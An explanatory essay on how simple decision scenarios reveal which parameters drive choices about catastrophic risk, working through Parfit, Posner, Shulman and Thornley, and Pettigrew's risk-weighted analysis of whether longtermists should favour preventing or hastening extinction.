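# Simple decision scenarios and what they show about choices under catastrophic risk

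## What is a stylised decision scenario, and how can it show which parameters matter?

A stylised decision scenario is a simplified choice between a few options, with a few possible outcomes and stated numbers for how likely and how good each outcome is. Philosophers and economists use such scenarios to study choices about catastrophic risk because real decisions involve so many uncertain quantities that it is hard to see which of them the answer depends on. A well-known starting point is the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

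Nobody disputes that peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, or that such a war is better than one that kills everyone. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the 99% war and the total war was very much greater, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the 99% war might still have nearly all of history ahead of them. A classical utilitarian, who counts the sum of happiness, would agree with him, and so would someone who cares little about that sum and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, places the passage in the history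 of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important priorities now.

We can turn Parfit's comparison into a decision by supposing that a government can remove either a 10% chance of the 99% war or a 1% chance of the total war, but not both. If it weighs each loss by its probability, the two options are equally good when the total war is ten times as bad as the 99% war, measured from peace. On the common view, the total war is less than twice as bad, because the difference between the two wars is smaller than the difference between peace and the 99% war. The government should then remove the chance of the 99% war. On Parfit's view, the total war could easily be more than ten times as bad, in which case the government should remove the chance of the total war. The two sides may agree about every probability, and their disagreement about this ratio affects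 the decision only because their estimates fall on different sides of ten.

### The parts of a scenario

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the vocabulary with a cook who must decide whether to crack one more egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is rotten. The options, or acts, are to crack the egg or leave it out, and the possible states of the world are that the egg is fresh or rotten. An option and a state together determine an outcome. Cracking the egg gives a large omelette if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten, while leaving it out gives a small omelette either way. To complete the scenario, the cook needs a probability for each state, a utility for each outcome (a number for how good it is), and a decision rule that uses these to rank the options.

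The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

We can give the large omelette a utility of 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0. If the egg has a 10% chance of being rotten, cracking it has an expected utility of 9 and leaving it out has an expected utility of 6, so the cook should crack it. The same is true for any chance below 40%.

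Choices about catastrophe differ from the cook's in two ways. First, they can change the probabilities. A government that pays for vaccines changes the probability of a pandemic, whereas the cook's choice doesn't affect whether the egg is fresh. Pettigrew therefore gives each option its own probabilities for the same set of outcomes. Second, the utilities in a moral scenario measure how good the world would be, whereas many economists use them to represent the chooser's preferences. For simplicity, Pettigrew measures how good the world would be as total human happiness minus total human suffering.

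In either use, the zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful, so Parfit was right to ask about them. The scenario's builder also chooses how finely to divide the outcomes. Under some rules this choice can change the verdict, which is called partition sensitivity.

"Catastrophic risk" has no single definition, and estimates of its probability depend on which definition is used. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, destroys humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse from which humanity recovers after many millennia would not count. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over a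 century at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times higher.

The American judge Richard Posner defined catastrophe differently in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), he meant risks whose worst case could end advanced civilisation, humanity or all life on Earth. Yet Posner modelled abrupt climate change as a permanent 20% loss of economic output, and Parson could not see how so small a loss had passed Posner's own screening. A wider definition generally means a higher probability and a smaller average loss, so a probability estimated under one definition is of little use alongside a loss estimated under another.

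### The smallest case

The smallest useful scenario has one catastrophe and one precaution. The catastrophe would cost V and has probability p. By paying c, someone can lower that probability to p − d. With c and V in the same unit, and zero for the outcome in which nobody pays and nothing happens, the expected utilities are:

- do nothing: −pV
- pay: −c − (p − d)V

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves dV − c, so paying is better if dV exceeds c. The baseline probability p cancels out. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 2% should therefore make the same choice if they agree on d, V and c. But p can still matter through its effect on d. The reduction d can't be larger than p, and if a precaution removes a fixed share of the risk, say a tenth, then d is p/10 and doubling p doubles the benefit.

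Posner used a shortcut that keeps p and leaves out d, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the yearly spending against a risk by the loss the catastrophe would cause, and treated the result as the probability implied by that spending. For an asteroid two kilometres across, he used spending of $4 million and a loss of $3 quadrillion (1.5 billion deaths at $2 million each), which implies a probability of about 1 in 800 million a year. Estimates of the actual probability were about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world was spending too little.

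Parson objects that the comparison ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk. If no measure could lower the risk, the right amount to spend would be zero, however probable the catastrophe. If a cheap measure could eliminate the risk, the right amount might be far below *pV*. To formalise this, he assumes that each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by *a*%, where *a* is a constant. The best level of spending is then *a* × *pV*, so Posner's test is correct only if *a* equals 1.

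Parson is willing to be lenient because Posner wanted only orders of magnitude, and that leniency seems fair for the asteroid. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 3,000, so by Parson's formula extra spending was worthwhile unless *a* was below roughly 1/3,000. Posner's conclusion probably holds despite the objection, though it depends on *a*, which his argument omitted.

Another limit of the test is that it covers only one catastrophe at a time. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that each potential catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. A government should therefore consider all of them together, and the precautions that pass the test individually may not be the best combination.

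### Break-even values and sensitivity analysis

A parameter is any number in the scenario that one can vary, and its break-even value is the value at which two options are equally good. In the smallest case, the break-even value of d is c/V. Sensitivity analysis means varying the parameters to see whether a different option becomes best. One can vary a single parameter while holding the rest fixed, or several at once. Pettigrew does both with his scenario of four possible futures.

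Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American programme, costing no more than $400 billion, against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five people in nine, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

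They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses for a statistical life (the value of small reductions in many people's risk that together save one life on average). That gives a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

The break-even values follow by arithmetic, moving one figure at a time:

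| Parameter | Figure used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | about 0.06 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | about $4.3 million |
| Cost of the programme | $400 billion | $646 billion |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | about 12% |

The verdict changes if either the cut in risk or the value of a life falls by 38%. The cut in risk matters more, because the value of a life is much better known. The Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million, well above the $4.3 million at which the verdict would change.

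The estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk rests on judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000, though they think 1 in 200 is a better estimate. Someone who thought 1 in 2,000 more realistic would have to reject the programme on these conservative figures, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the disagreement. In practice, a choice depends on a parameter when the parameter's break-even value falls within the range that informed people find credible.

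Their calculation doesn't use their estimate of the baseline risk. They put the chance of a global catastrophe at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, and spend several pages defending the sources of that figure. The figure helps make d plausible, because the programme would need to remove about a twentieth of the ten-year risk to cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

Changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because the effects multiply. If either the cut in risk or the value of a life is a quarter lower, the benefit is about $485 billion, still more than the programme costs. If both are a quarter lower, the benefit falls to about $363 billion, which is less than the cost. Favourable changes multiply too. With a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit more than 20 times the cost, compared with about 1.6 times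 under the cautious figures. Most of that change comes from the fivefold increase in the cut, which is again the least certain input.

Some scenarios have a break-even point so close to the central estimates that almost any revision crosses it. Parson shows this with Posner's treatment of a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared might start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Posner put the project's net benefit at $400 million before counting that danger, and the expected cost of the danger at $500 million, so the collider should not run. He used an annual probability of 1 in 10 million. If the probability is instead 1 in 500 million, the upper bound given by a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, the expected cost falls to about $10 million and the collider should run. If Posner's probability is kept but a human life is given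 an ordinary value, the expected cost is at least 40 times his figure. The analysis identifies the numbers that decide the result, but nobody can determine them precisely, and Parson doubts that anyone would make the decision on such a basis.

### What should decide a choice, and what does

Asking which parameters drive a choice can mean asking which numbers ought to settle it, given certain values and a decision rule, or which features of the problem actually influence people. A calculation can answer the first question, but the second requires observing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise separates normative theories of choice from descriptive ones such as prospect theory, which responds to the finding that people typically do not maximise expected utility. Parfit's remark about most people was descriptive, while his own view of the gaps was normative.

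The parameters that should matter to a decision can differ sharply from those that influence people. In the smallest case, the baseline probability p should make no difference once d is fixed. But the research on risk perception that Posner consulted found that people tend to ignore probabilities below some threshold, unless the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, in which case they tend to overestimate the danger. Both the baseline probability and the character of the danger may therefore strongly affect what people do.

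Posner mixed the two questions. He divided the value of a life by 100 wherever the probability of death fell below one in a million, partly because people tend to disregard tiny risks. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, and the resulting figures are strange. An asteroid ten kilometres across, which would kill all 6 billion people then alive, is counted as a loss of $600 trillion. That is a fifth of the loss Posner assigned to the two-kilometre asteroid, which would kill a quarter as many people.

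### A rule that takes account of risk

How people choose can still be a reason to reconsider how they should choose. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two preferences that most people share. They prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Under expected utility, both comparisons depend on whether 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0), so no utilities can fit both preferences. This conflict, known as the Allais paradox, has led some theorists to look for a rule that permits such choices.

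Buchak (2014), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility leaves out something a rational person may care about, namely where an outcome stands among all the outcomes an option could produce. Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. Put an option's outcomes in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Then:

REU = u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + R(chance of uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

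The chooser starts with the worst outcome, since the option guarantees at least that much, and adds each possible improvement in turn. The function R(x) sets how much an improvement counts when the chance of getting it is x, and rises from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the formula reduces to expected utility. A common choice is R(x) = x^k, where k is the risk exponent. The chooser is risk-neutral if k = 1 and risk-averse if k is above 1, because a higher k gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

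Pettigrew's birdwatcher example works equally well with lives. One option produces 49 happy lives for certain. The other has a 50% chance of producing 100 and a 50% chance of producing none. Expected utility favours the gamble, by 50 to 49. Under REU, the certain option is still worth 49, but the gamble is worth 0.5^k × 100. REU therefore favours the certain option once 0.5^k is below 0.49, which requires a k of only about 1.03.

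Such a small departure from neutrality is enough because the two options were nearly equal to begin with. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderate, the gamble is worth only about 35 lives, and at k = 2 only 25. The exponent discounts small chances proportionally much more than large ones. With k = 1.5, an 80% chance of 100 lives is worth about 72, not far below its expected value of 80, while a 10% chance is worth about 3, less than a third of its expected value.

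Whether such a rule is rational is still disputed. Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes in Allais's case so that winning nothing after refusing a sure million includes the regret, which removes the contradiction. The most common objection to REU and similar rules is that people who follow them may make plans they will later want to abandon.

Applied to the smallest case, REU brings the baseline probability back. With R(x) = x^k, the precaution is worth its cost if

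V × [(1 − p + d)^k − (1 − p)^k] > c

and for a small d the left-hand side is close to k(1 − p)^(k−1) × dV. When the catastrophe is improbable this is roughly k times dV, so someone with k = 2 should be willing to pay about twice as much as someone who maximises expected utility. At p = 0.5 the two should pay the same. At p = 0.9 the risk-averse person should pay only a fifth as much, because escaping the catastrophe has by then become the unlikely good outcome whose weight a high k reduces. All of this assumes that the catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen. Pettigrew's four futures include one that is worse than extinction.

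## What does a scenario with four possible futures recommend?

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep a large sum of money, leaving the world as it is, or give it to one of two invented charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of human extinction and tries to make future lives happier, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. With one set of probabilities and values, expected utility ranks the Happy Future Fund first and the Quiet End Foundation last, but a moderately risk-averse version of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) reverses the order.

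### The futures and their numbers

In the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years with a steady population of about ten billion, and nearly everyone lives a life of extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. The long miserable future has the same length and population, but nearly everyone lives in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. In the extinction future, humanity dies out within a century after a mediocre existence. The middling future covers outcomes of roughly the same value in between, such as a billion years of mixed lives, some happy and many miserable, or a shorter history with higher average wellbeing.

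The unit of value is one year of human life at the level of the long happy future. That future has ten billion people living for a billion years, so it is worth 10^19 units. Pettigrew values the long miserable future at -10^19, because he assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He values the middling future at 10^11, the same as one decade of the long happy future. The middling future also includes a billion years at a mediocre level, so an average year of life at that level must be worth only a hundred-millionth of a unit. A century at that rate is worth 10^4, which is the value he gives extinction.

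| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 0.98999 |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 10^-2 (1 in 100) |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 (1 in 10 million) |

The middling future has nearly all the probability because it can come about in so many ways. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. Pettigrew grants this ratio to longtermists, who point to the rise in average well-being over the past thousand years and expect it to continue.

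On this scale, the values of the two extreme futures are far larger in magnitude than the other two. The difference between humanity dying out this century and carrying on for a billion mediocre years is a hundred-millionth of the difference between the mediocre future and the long happy one. Most people would think the first difference matters a great deal.

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-5, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. (The paper's wording is "one in ten thousand", but its figure is one in a hundred thousand.) The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion to their original size, so a donation to the Happy Future Fund multiplies each of them by 1 + 10^-5/0.99, or about 1.00001. Almost all of the probability taken from extinction therefore goes to the middling future. The probability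 of the long happy future rises by about one in ten billion, and that of the long miserable future by about one in a trillion.

A charity that works for happy futures can also make a miserable one more likely. The simplest reason is that preventing extinction keeps every kind of long future open, including the bad kind. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that protective work can backfire. Virologists sometimes engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for them, and such a virus could escape, or someone could use it to hold whole societies to ransom. Pettigrew thinks research on nuclear safety and AI safety carries a similar danger, because a study of the worst uses of a technology can serve as a blueprint for them.

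That version used letters instead of numbers, and its probability shifts were much less favorable to the longtermist than those in the later version. The Happy Future Fund raised the chance of the long miserable future by a third as much as it raised the chance of the long happy one, and the Quiet End Foundation lowered both by the same amount. Expected utility would therefore have ranked the Quiet End Foundation above doing nothing if the long misery was even slightly worse than the long happiness was good. The later version's proportional shifts raise the chance of the happy future by a hundred times as much as the chance of the miserable one.

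### The calculation under expected utility

If the donor does nothing, the expected utility is

10^-5 × 10^19 + 0.98999 × 10^11 + 10^-2 × 10^4 − 10^-7 × 10^19 ≈ 9.91 × 10^13

The long happy future contributes 100 trillion units, the long miserable future subtracts 1 trillion, and the middling future adds about 0.1 trillion. Extinction contributes a negligible 100 units. The Happy Future Fund increases the size of every term except the extinction term by about one part in 99,000, so it raises the total by about 1.001 billion units. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the total by the same amount.

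A billion units is a billion years of life at the highest level. Pettigrew supposes that the same money could instead save a hundred young children from a fatal illness with certainty, which would add about 7,000 years of life. At 70 years per child, the children's charity would need to save more than 14 million children to match the Happy Future Fund, even if each year counted as a full unit. This illustrates the usual argument for longtermism, that a tiny change in probability is worth more than a large and certain benefit because the future it concerns is so big.

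### The calculation under REU

With R(x) = x^1.5, the REU of doing nothing, built up from the worst outcome, is

−10^19 + (1 − 10^-7)^1.5 × (10^19 + 10^4) + 0.9899999^1.5 × (10^11 − 10^4) + (10^-5)^1.5 × (10^19 − 10^11) ≈ −1.09 × 10^12

The first two terms add up to about −1.5 trillion. The step up to the middling future adds 0.1 trillion and the step up to the long happy future adds 0.32 trillion, for a total of about −1.09 trillion. With the probabilities for each charity, the Happy Future Fund lowers this total by about 8.9 million units and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about 8.9 million. Pettigrew gives only the order of the three options, but these amounts follow from his figures. They are in the same unit as before, because under REU an outcome that is certain is worth exactly its utility.

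The effect of giving to the Happy Future Fund, compared with doing nothing, divides up as follows:

| Future | Change in probability | Effect on expected utility | Effect on REU (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +1.01 × 10^-10 | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Middling | just under +10^-5 | +1.0 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | −10^-5 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Long miserable | +1.01 × 10^-12 | −10.1 million | −15.2 million |
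| Total | 0 | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

The long happy future accounts for nearly all the difference between the two totals. Its contribution falls from 1,010 million to under 5 million, while the loss from the long miserable future grows by only half.

### Why the order reverses

Under expected utility, each future's weight is its probability, so the long happy future has a hundred times the weight of the long miserable one. Under REU with k = 1.5, the weight of the best outcome is R applied to its probability, which is (10^-5)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10^-8. This is roughly 1/316 of its probability. The weight of the worst outcome is 1 minus R applied to the chance of avoiding it, which is 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^-7. This is about 1.5 times its probability. The long miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the long happy one.

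The ratio is closer to three to one for the small changes that a donation makes. A 1% rise in the chance of a future raises its weight by about 1.5% if it is the long happy one, but by 1% if it is the long miserable one. A three-to-one ratio is still more than enough to reverse the verdict, because the middling future adds too little to make up the difference.

The result arises because the risk-averse donor gives almost no weight to the long happy future, which is so improbable. It doesn't come from an intense fear of the worst outcome, since the donor treats a one in ten million chance of misery as if it were one and a half in ten million, almost as a risk-neutral donor would.

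Doing nothing is worth about −1.09 trillion units and certain extinction would be worth 10,000, so this donor should prefer certain extinction to the world as it is. The donor's preference for the Quiet End Foundation therefore reflects a judgement that humanity's future as a whole is a bad gamble, and isn't just an effect of very small shifts in probability. Pettigrew calls k = 1.5 moderate based on small gambles like the birdwatcher's, but someone who accepts it for those gambles may be surprised that it also commits them to preferring extinction.

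Under both rules, the donor does more good by influencing the distant future than by helping people alive today, but the two rules favor opposite directions of influence. Adding the same benefit to every future raises REU by exactly that benefit, so saving a hundred children is still worth at most about 7,000 units. Under REU, donating to the Quiet End Foundation is worth 8.9 million units, as much as saving about 127,000 children.

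A simpler forerunner of the scenario shows why a scenario needs to state its starting probabilities. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) has only three futures: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy future lives, and a trillion miserable ones. A £100 gift to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy future by 0.0002 percentage points and the chance of the miserable one by 0.0001. The same gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers both chances by 0.0001 percentage points. The post concludes that even a slightly risk-averse donor will choose the Quiet End Foundation, but it never states how likely each future was initially.

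Expected utility depends only on the shifts in probability, but REU also depends on the starting probabilities. If the happy trillion starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance and the miserable trillion is very unlikely, REU ranks the Quiet End Foundation above the Happy Future Fund once k reaches about 1.04. If the happy trillion starts with an even chance, a donor with k = 1.5 should still choose the Happy Future Fund. The claim about slight risk aversion is right only when the good future starts out unlikely, as in the version with four futures.

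### From the calculation to a moral conclusion

Pettigrew needs a further argument to get from a ranking under REU to a claim about what people ought to do. He bases it on a division of labour within consequentialism, the view that the best outcomes are those with the most good in them. Consequentialism sets the aims of moral action, but a donor who can't be sure what a gift will bring about also needs a rule for pursuing them. Longtermists usually use expected utility as that rule, but he thinks consequentialism doesn't require them to.

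His first argument has four premises:

1. The morally correct choice is the one required by the correct decision theory, applied to some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is REU.
3. The chooser supplies the probabilities and the attitude to risk, provided these are rational and reasonable, and morality supplies the utilities.
4. In our actual situation, a moderately risk-averse person maximises REU by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

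He concludes that anyone who is even mildly risk-averse ought morally to give to the Quiet End Foundation. The premises don't justify the shift from "moderately" to "mildly". They support the conclusion only for people whose k is high enough to reverse the ranking, and in this scenario a k barely above 1 is too low. Premise 4 also assumes that the scenario's numbers fairly represent the real world, which is a much stronger claim than the result of the calculation. A second argument replaces the donor's attitude to risk with one drawn from everybody affected, and would extend the conclusion to donors who are not risk-averse.

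Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make the same point without numbers. If humanity survives, its future could go several ways, one of them miserable. Making extinction more likely lowers the chance of the miserable future, so it might be the better option given enough risk aversion. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh resist the practical conclusion, partly because, by a risk-averse donor's standards, working directly to prevent miserable futures might do more good than hastening extinction.

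Pettigrew does not endorse the practical conclusion either. In the 2021 post he says he thinks we have no obligation to hasten extinction, and that people who agree need to find where the argument fails. He ends the working paper by admitting that he doesn't know what to conclude. He hopes it won't lead anyone to redirect their giving or reject effective altruism, the movement within which longtermists make these arguments. He wants readers to think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions. He keeps this stance in the version published in *The Monist* in 2024. There he challenges the most common argument for longtermism, which depends on a decision rule that the argument's defenders have mostly taken for granted.

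### Which assumption to give up

Someone who is sure that we shouldn't hasten extinction can treat the argument as a reductio, because premises that lead to a false conclusion can't all be true. The reductio doesn't show which premise is false. In the published abstract, Pettigrew expects many readers to blame either the consequentialism or the axiology (the account of what makes outcomes good or bad), and he takes no side. Premise 2, the decision rule, could also be the false one.

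The axiology counts only pleasure and pain, and makes the long miserable future exactly as bad as the long happy one is good. A reader might hold that the existence of thinking, moral beings is valuable in itself, which would make both long futures better and could restore the case for preventing extinction. Pettigrew replies that we value these beings for what they can do, such as loving one another and making art and science. They never do these things in the long miserable future, so he sees no value to add there. Changing the axiology can also weaken the longtermist's case. Some people think the worst pain is much worse than the greatest pleasure is good, and Pettigrew notes in a footnote to the earlier version that expected utility itself might then favour the Quiet End Foundation.

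If we give up consequentialism, duties can rule out some options regardless of how much good they would do. For example, we might owe it to earlier generations not to end humanity, because they worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that it would continue. Pettigrew answers that they wanted humanity to continue in a way they would have thought good, so this duty doesn't forbid ending it to avoid universal misery. That seems right if the misery is certain. It is much less convincing when the chance of misery is one in ten million and the chance of great happiness is a hundred times higher, since it is hard to believe that those generations would have wanted us to end humanity at those odds.

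Longtermists may find this appeal to duties awkward for another reason. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that the expected good at stake in the far future is so large that even non-consequentialists should give it priority. Anyone who accepts that can't easily say that duties settle the matter when risk aversion favors the other choice. They could reply that the stakes here are smaller, since the Quiet End Foundation's gain under REU is less than a hundredth of the Happy Future Fund's gain under expected utility theory. But that smaller gain is still 8.9 million years of the best possible life, which is a great deal to set aside.

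The remaining option is to conclude that REU is at fault. Much of its appeal is that it permits choices that seem reasonable but that expected utility forbids, such as the birdwatcher's safe option. If fitting our judgements about cases counts in its favour, a verdict that almost everyone finds absurd must count against it. But expected utility also does badly by this test. It requires the donor to let 14 million children die to reduce the probability of extinction by one in a hundred thousand, and many people would find that almost as hard to accept.

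Of these three responses, only rejecting REU lets a longtermist keep the original argument for the Happy Future Fund. That argument relied on both the axiology and the consequentialism, so a longtermist who rejects either one needs a new argument.

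## Which numbers in the four-future scenario decide the verdict?

At k = 1.5, the verdict for the Quiet End Foundation hardly depends on how likely extinction is or on how much a gift changes that likelihood. Fairly small changes to the probability or value of either extreme future, or to the value of the middling future, reverse the verdict. Pettigrew thoroughly tested the likelihood of extinction and the effect of a gift, but he left several of the other numbers fixed.

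### Pettigrew's own variations

Pettigrew calls his 1 in 100 chance of extinction this century conservative. He notes that Ord puts it at 1 in 6 and that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 1 in 50 in August 2022. When he recalculated the result for probabilities of extinction from 0 to 1, the Quiet End Foundation ranked above the Happy Future Fund every time, for any k of 1.5 or more. The ranking also stayed the same when he varied how much a gift changes the probability of extinction, using values from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, and up to 1 at k = 1.5.

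He then turned to the values, arguing that counting animals or artificial minds as well as humans doesn't help the longtermist much, because the extra minds could be happy in one long future and miserable in the other. Multiplying every value by the same factor doesn't change the verdict. If the extra minds would exist only in the long futures, both the happiness and the misery grow while the value of extinction stays the same, which widens the gap between the charities.

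The long happy future might also contain goods that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one, such as art, science and philosophy. If these are valuable apart from the pleasure they give, the happy future is worth more than 10^19 units and the miserable future is no worse than before. Pettigrew finds that at k = 1.5 the verdict holds until the happy future's value is multiplied by about 2.5, and that at k = 1.6 it still holds when that value is multiplied by 8.

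In Pettigrew's last variation, both charities spend part of the gift on improving whatever future there is. Relative to the long miserable future, each makes the middling future n times as likely and the long happy future 2n times as likely. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation as n rises. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew concedes that his conclusion is no longer robust and that the ranking of the charities can become very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion. He suggests that a longtermist might respond by working more to improve the future and less to prolong it, though at k = 2 the shift would have to be dramatic.

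### The condition behind the results

Pettigrew presents these results as graphs and doesn't give a general condition for them. One follows from the REU formula and his original assumption that a gift changes the probabilities of the surviving futures in proportion. Suppose that a gift to the Happy Future Fund multiplies each of those probabilities by 1 + e, where e is tiny. The gift then changes the weight of each of the three steps in the REU sum:

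- The step from the long miserable future up to extinction has a size of about |U(miserable)|. Its weight falls by about k × e × P(miserable).
- The step from extinction up to the middling future has a size of about U(middling). Its weight rises by about k × e × P(happy or middling)^k.
- The step from the middling future up to the long happy future has a size of about U(happy). Its weight rises by about k × e × P(happy)^k.

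Since k × e appears in all three, it cancels. The donor should therefore try to prevent extinction if

P(happy)^k × U(happy) + P(happy or middling)^k × U(middling) > P(miserable) × |U(miserable)|

and should try to hasten it if the left-hand side is smaller. The condition treats the value of extinction as zero, which is harmless because 10^4 is negligible next to the other values.

At k = 1.5, the long happy future adds about 3.16 × 10^11 to the left-hand side and the middling future adds about 0.99 × 10^11, for a total of 4.15 × 10^11. The right-hand side is 10^12, more than twice as large, so the Quiet End Foundation wins. Lowering k raises the left-hand side without changing the right-hand side, and the two are equal when k is about 1.41.

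That break-even value is close to the k of 1.5 that Pettigrew uses. A 50% chance of creating 100 happy lives is worth about 35 certain lives at k = 1.5 and about 38 at k = 1.41. Whether the donor should help to end humanity depends on which valuation is right, and few people could say with confidence which one they hold.

### Why extinction's probability and the gift's effect don't matter

The size of the gift's effect is part of e, which cancels. Making the gift a thousand times as effective would multiply the good or harm it does by a thousand, but wouldn't change whether it does good or harm.

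The cancellation is exact only for small effects. A donor with k = 1.4 should give to the Happy Future Fund, because the left-hand side is then about 1.10 × 10^12, but should also prefer certain extinction to the world as it is. REU gives a good outcome proportionally more weight as it becomes more likely, so a small cut in its probability lowers the total value more per unit than removing it altogether. The two preferences occur together only when k is between about 1.38 and 1.41. Above that range, the donor should regard both small steps towards extinction and certain extinction as improvements, which is why Pettigrew found the same order at every size of effect.

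The probability of extinction affects the condition only through P(happy or middling), which is 0.99 in the original scenario. If we raise the chance of extinction to Ord's 1 in 6 and lower the chance of the middling future by the same amount, P(happy or middling) falls to 0.83. The left-hand side drops from 4.15 × 10^11 to about 3.92 × 10^11, and the break-even k moves from 1.409 to 1.407. People who disagree about the chance of extinction should therefore get almost the same break-even k. The verdict depends mainly on how good or bad the alternatives to extinction are, and how likely each of them is if humanity survives.

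### The numbers that can reverse the verdict

The condition also shows how much each of the other parameters would have to change, on its own, to make the two charities equally good. The following changes all favour the Happy Future Fund.

| Parameter | Pettigrew's figure | Break-even change at k = 1.5 | Break-even change at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the long happy future | 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 times as likely | 30 times as likely |
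| Value of the long happy future | 10^19 | 2.85 times as good | about 900 times as good |
| Probability of the long miserable future | 1 in 10 million | 2.4 times less likely | 10 times less likely |
| Value of the long miserable future | −10^19 | 2.4 times less bad | 10 times less bad |
| Value of the middling future | 10^11 | 6.9 times as good | 10.2 times as good |
| Probability of extinction | 1 in 100 | none | none |
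| Effect of the gift on extinction | 1 in 100,000 | none | none |

The factor of 2.85 for the value of the long happy future is a little higher than Pettigrew's 2.5. At k = 1.6, the condition gives about 9, compared with his 8. He states his figures in the caption to a graph, so they may be rough readings from it. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

At k = 1.5, the verdict is most sensitive to the probability of the long happy future, which Pettigrew never varies by itself. If that probability is slightly more than 1 in 50,000, the donor should switch to the Happy Future Fund. At k = 2 it matters much less. Squaring a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives a weight of 1 in 10 billion, so even a much better or more likely happy future adds little. The middling future is nearly certain, so it keeps almost all of its weight.

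The condition also explains the variation in which Pettigrew's result stopped being robust. The middling future already has nearly all the probability, so making it n times as likely relative to the miserable future in effect divides the miserable future's probability by n. The long happy future becomes twice as likely, whatever n is. At k = 1.5, that doubling alone almost makes the two sides equal, and the verdict changes when n is about 1.01. It changes at about 4.97 when k = 1.7 and at about 9.8 when k = 2, in line with the results he reports.

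This variation is a strange way to model a donation, though, because the same gift that changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 also halves the chance of a billion years of misery if n = 2. At k = 1.5, the improvements to the future would be worth about 1.3 trillion units, and the change in the chance of extinction only about 7.5 million. A donor who could buy those improvements should hardly care which charity provides them. The variation makes more sense as a test of what happens if the future is less threatening than Pettigrew first assumed.

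### The value of the middling future

Multiplying the middling future's value by seven reverses the verdict at k = 1.5. This change is tiny on the scale of the scenario, since it raises the value from one decade of the long happy future to seven decades. If the middling future is a billion years of mediocre lives, the value of an average year rises from about a third of a second at the highest level of happiness to a little over two seconds.

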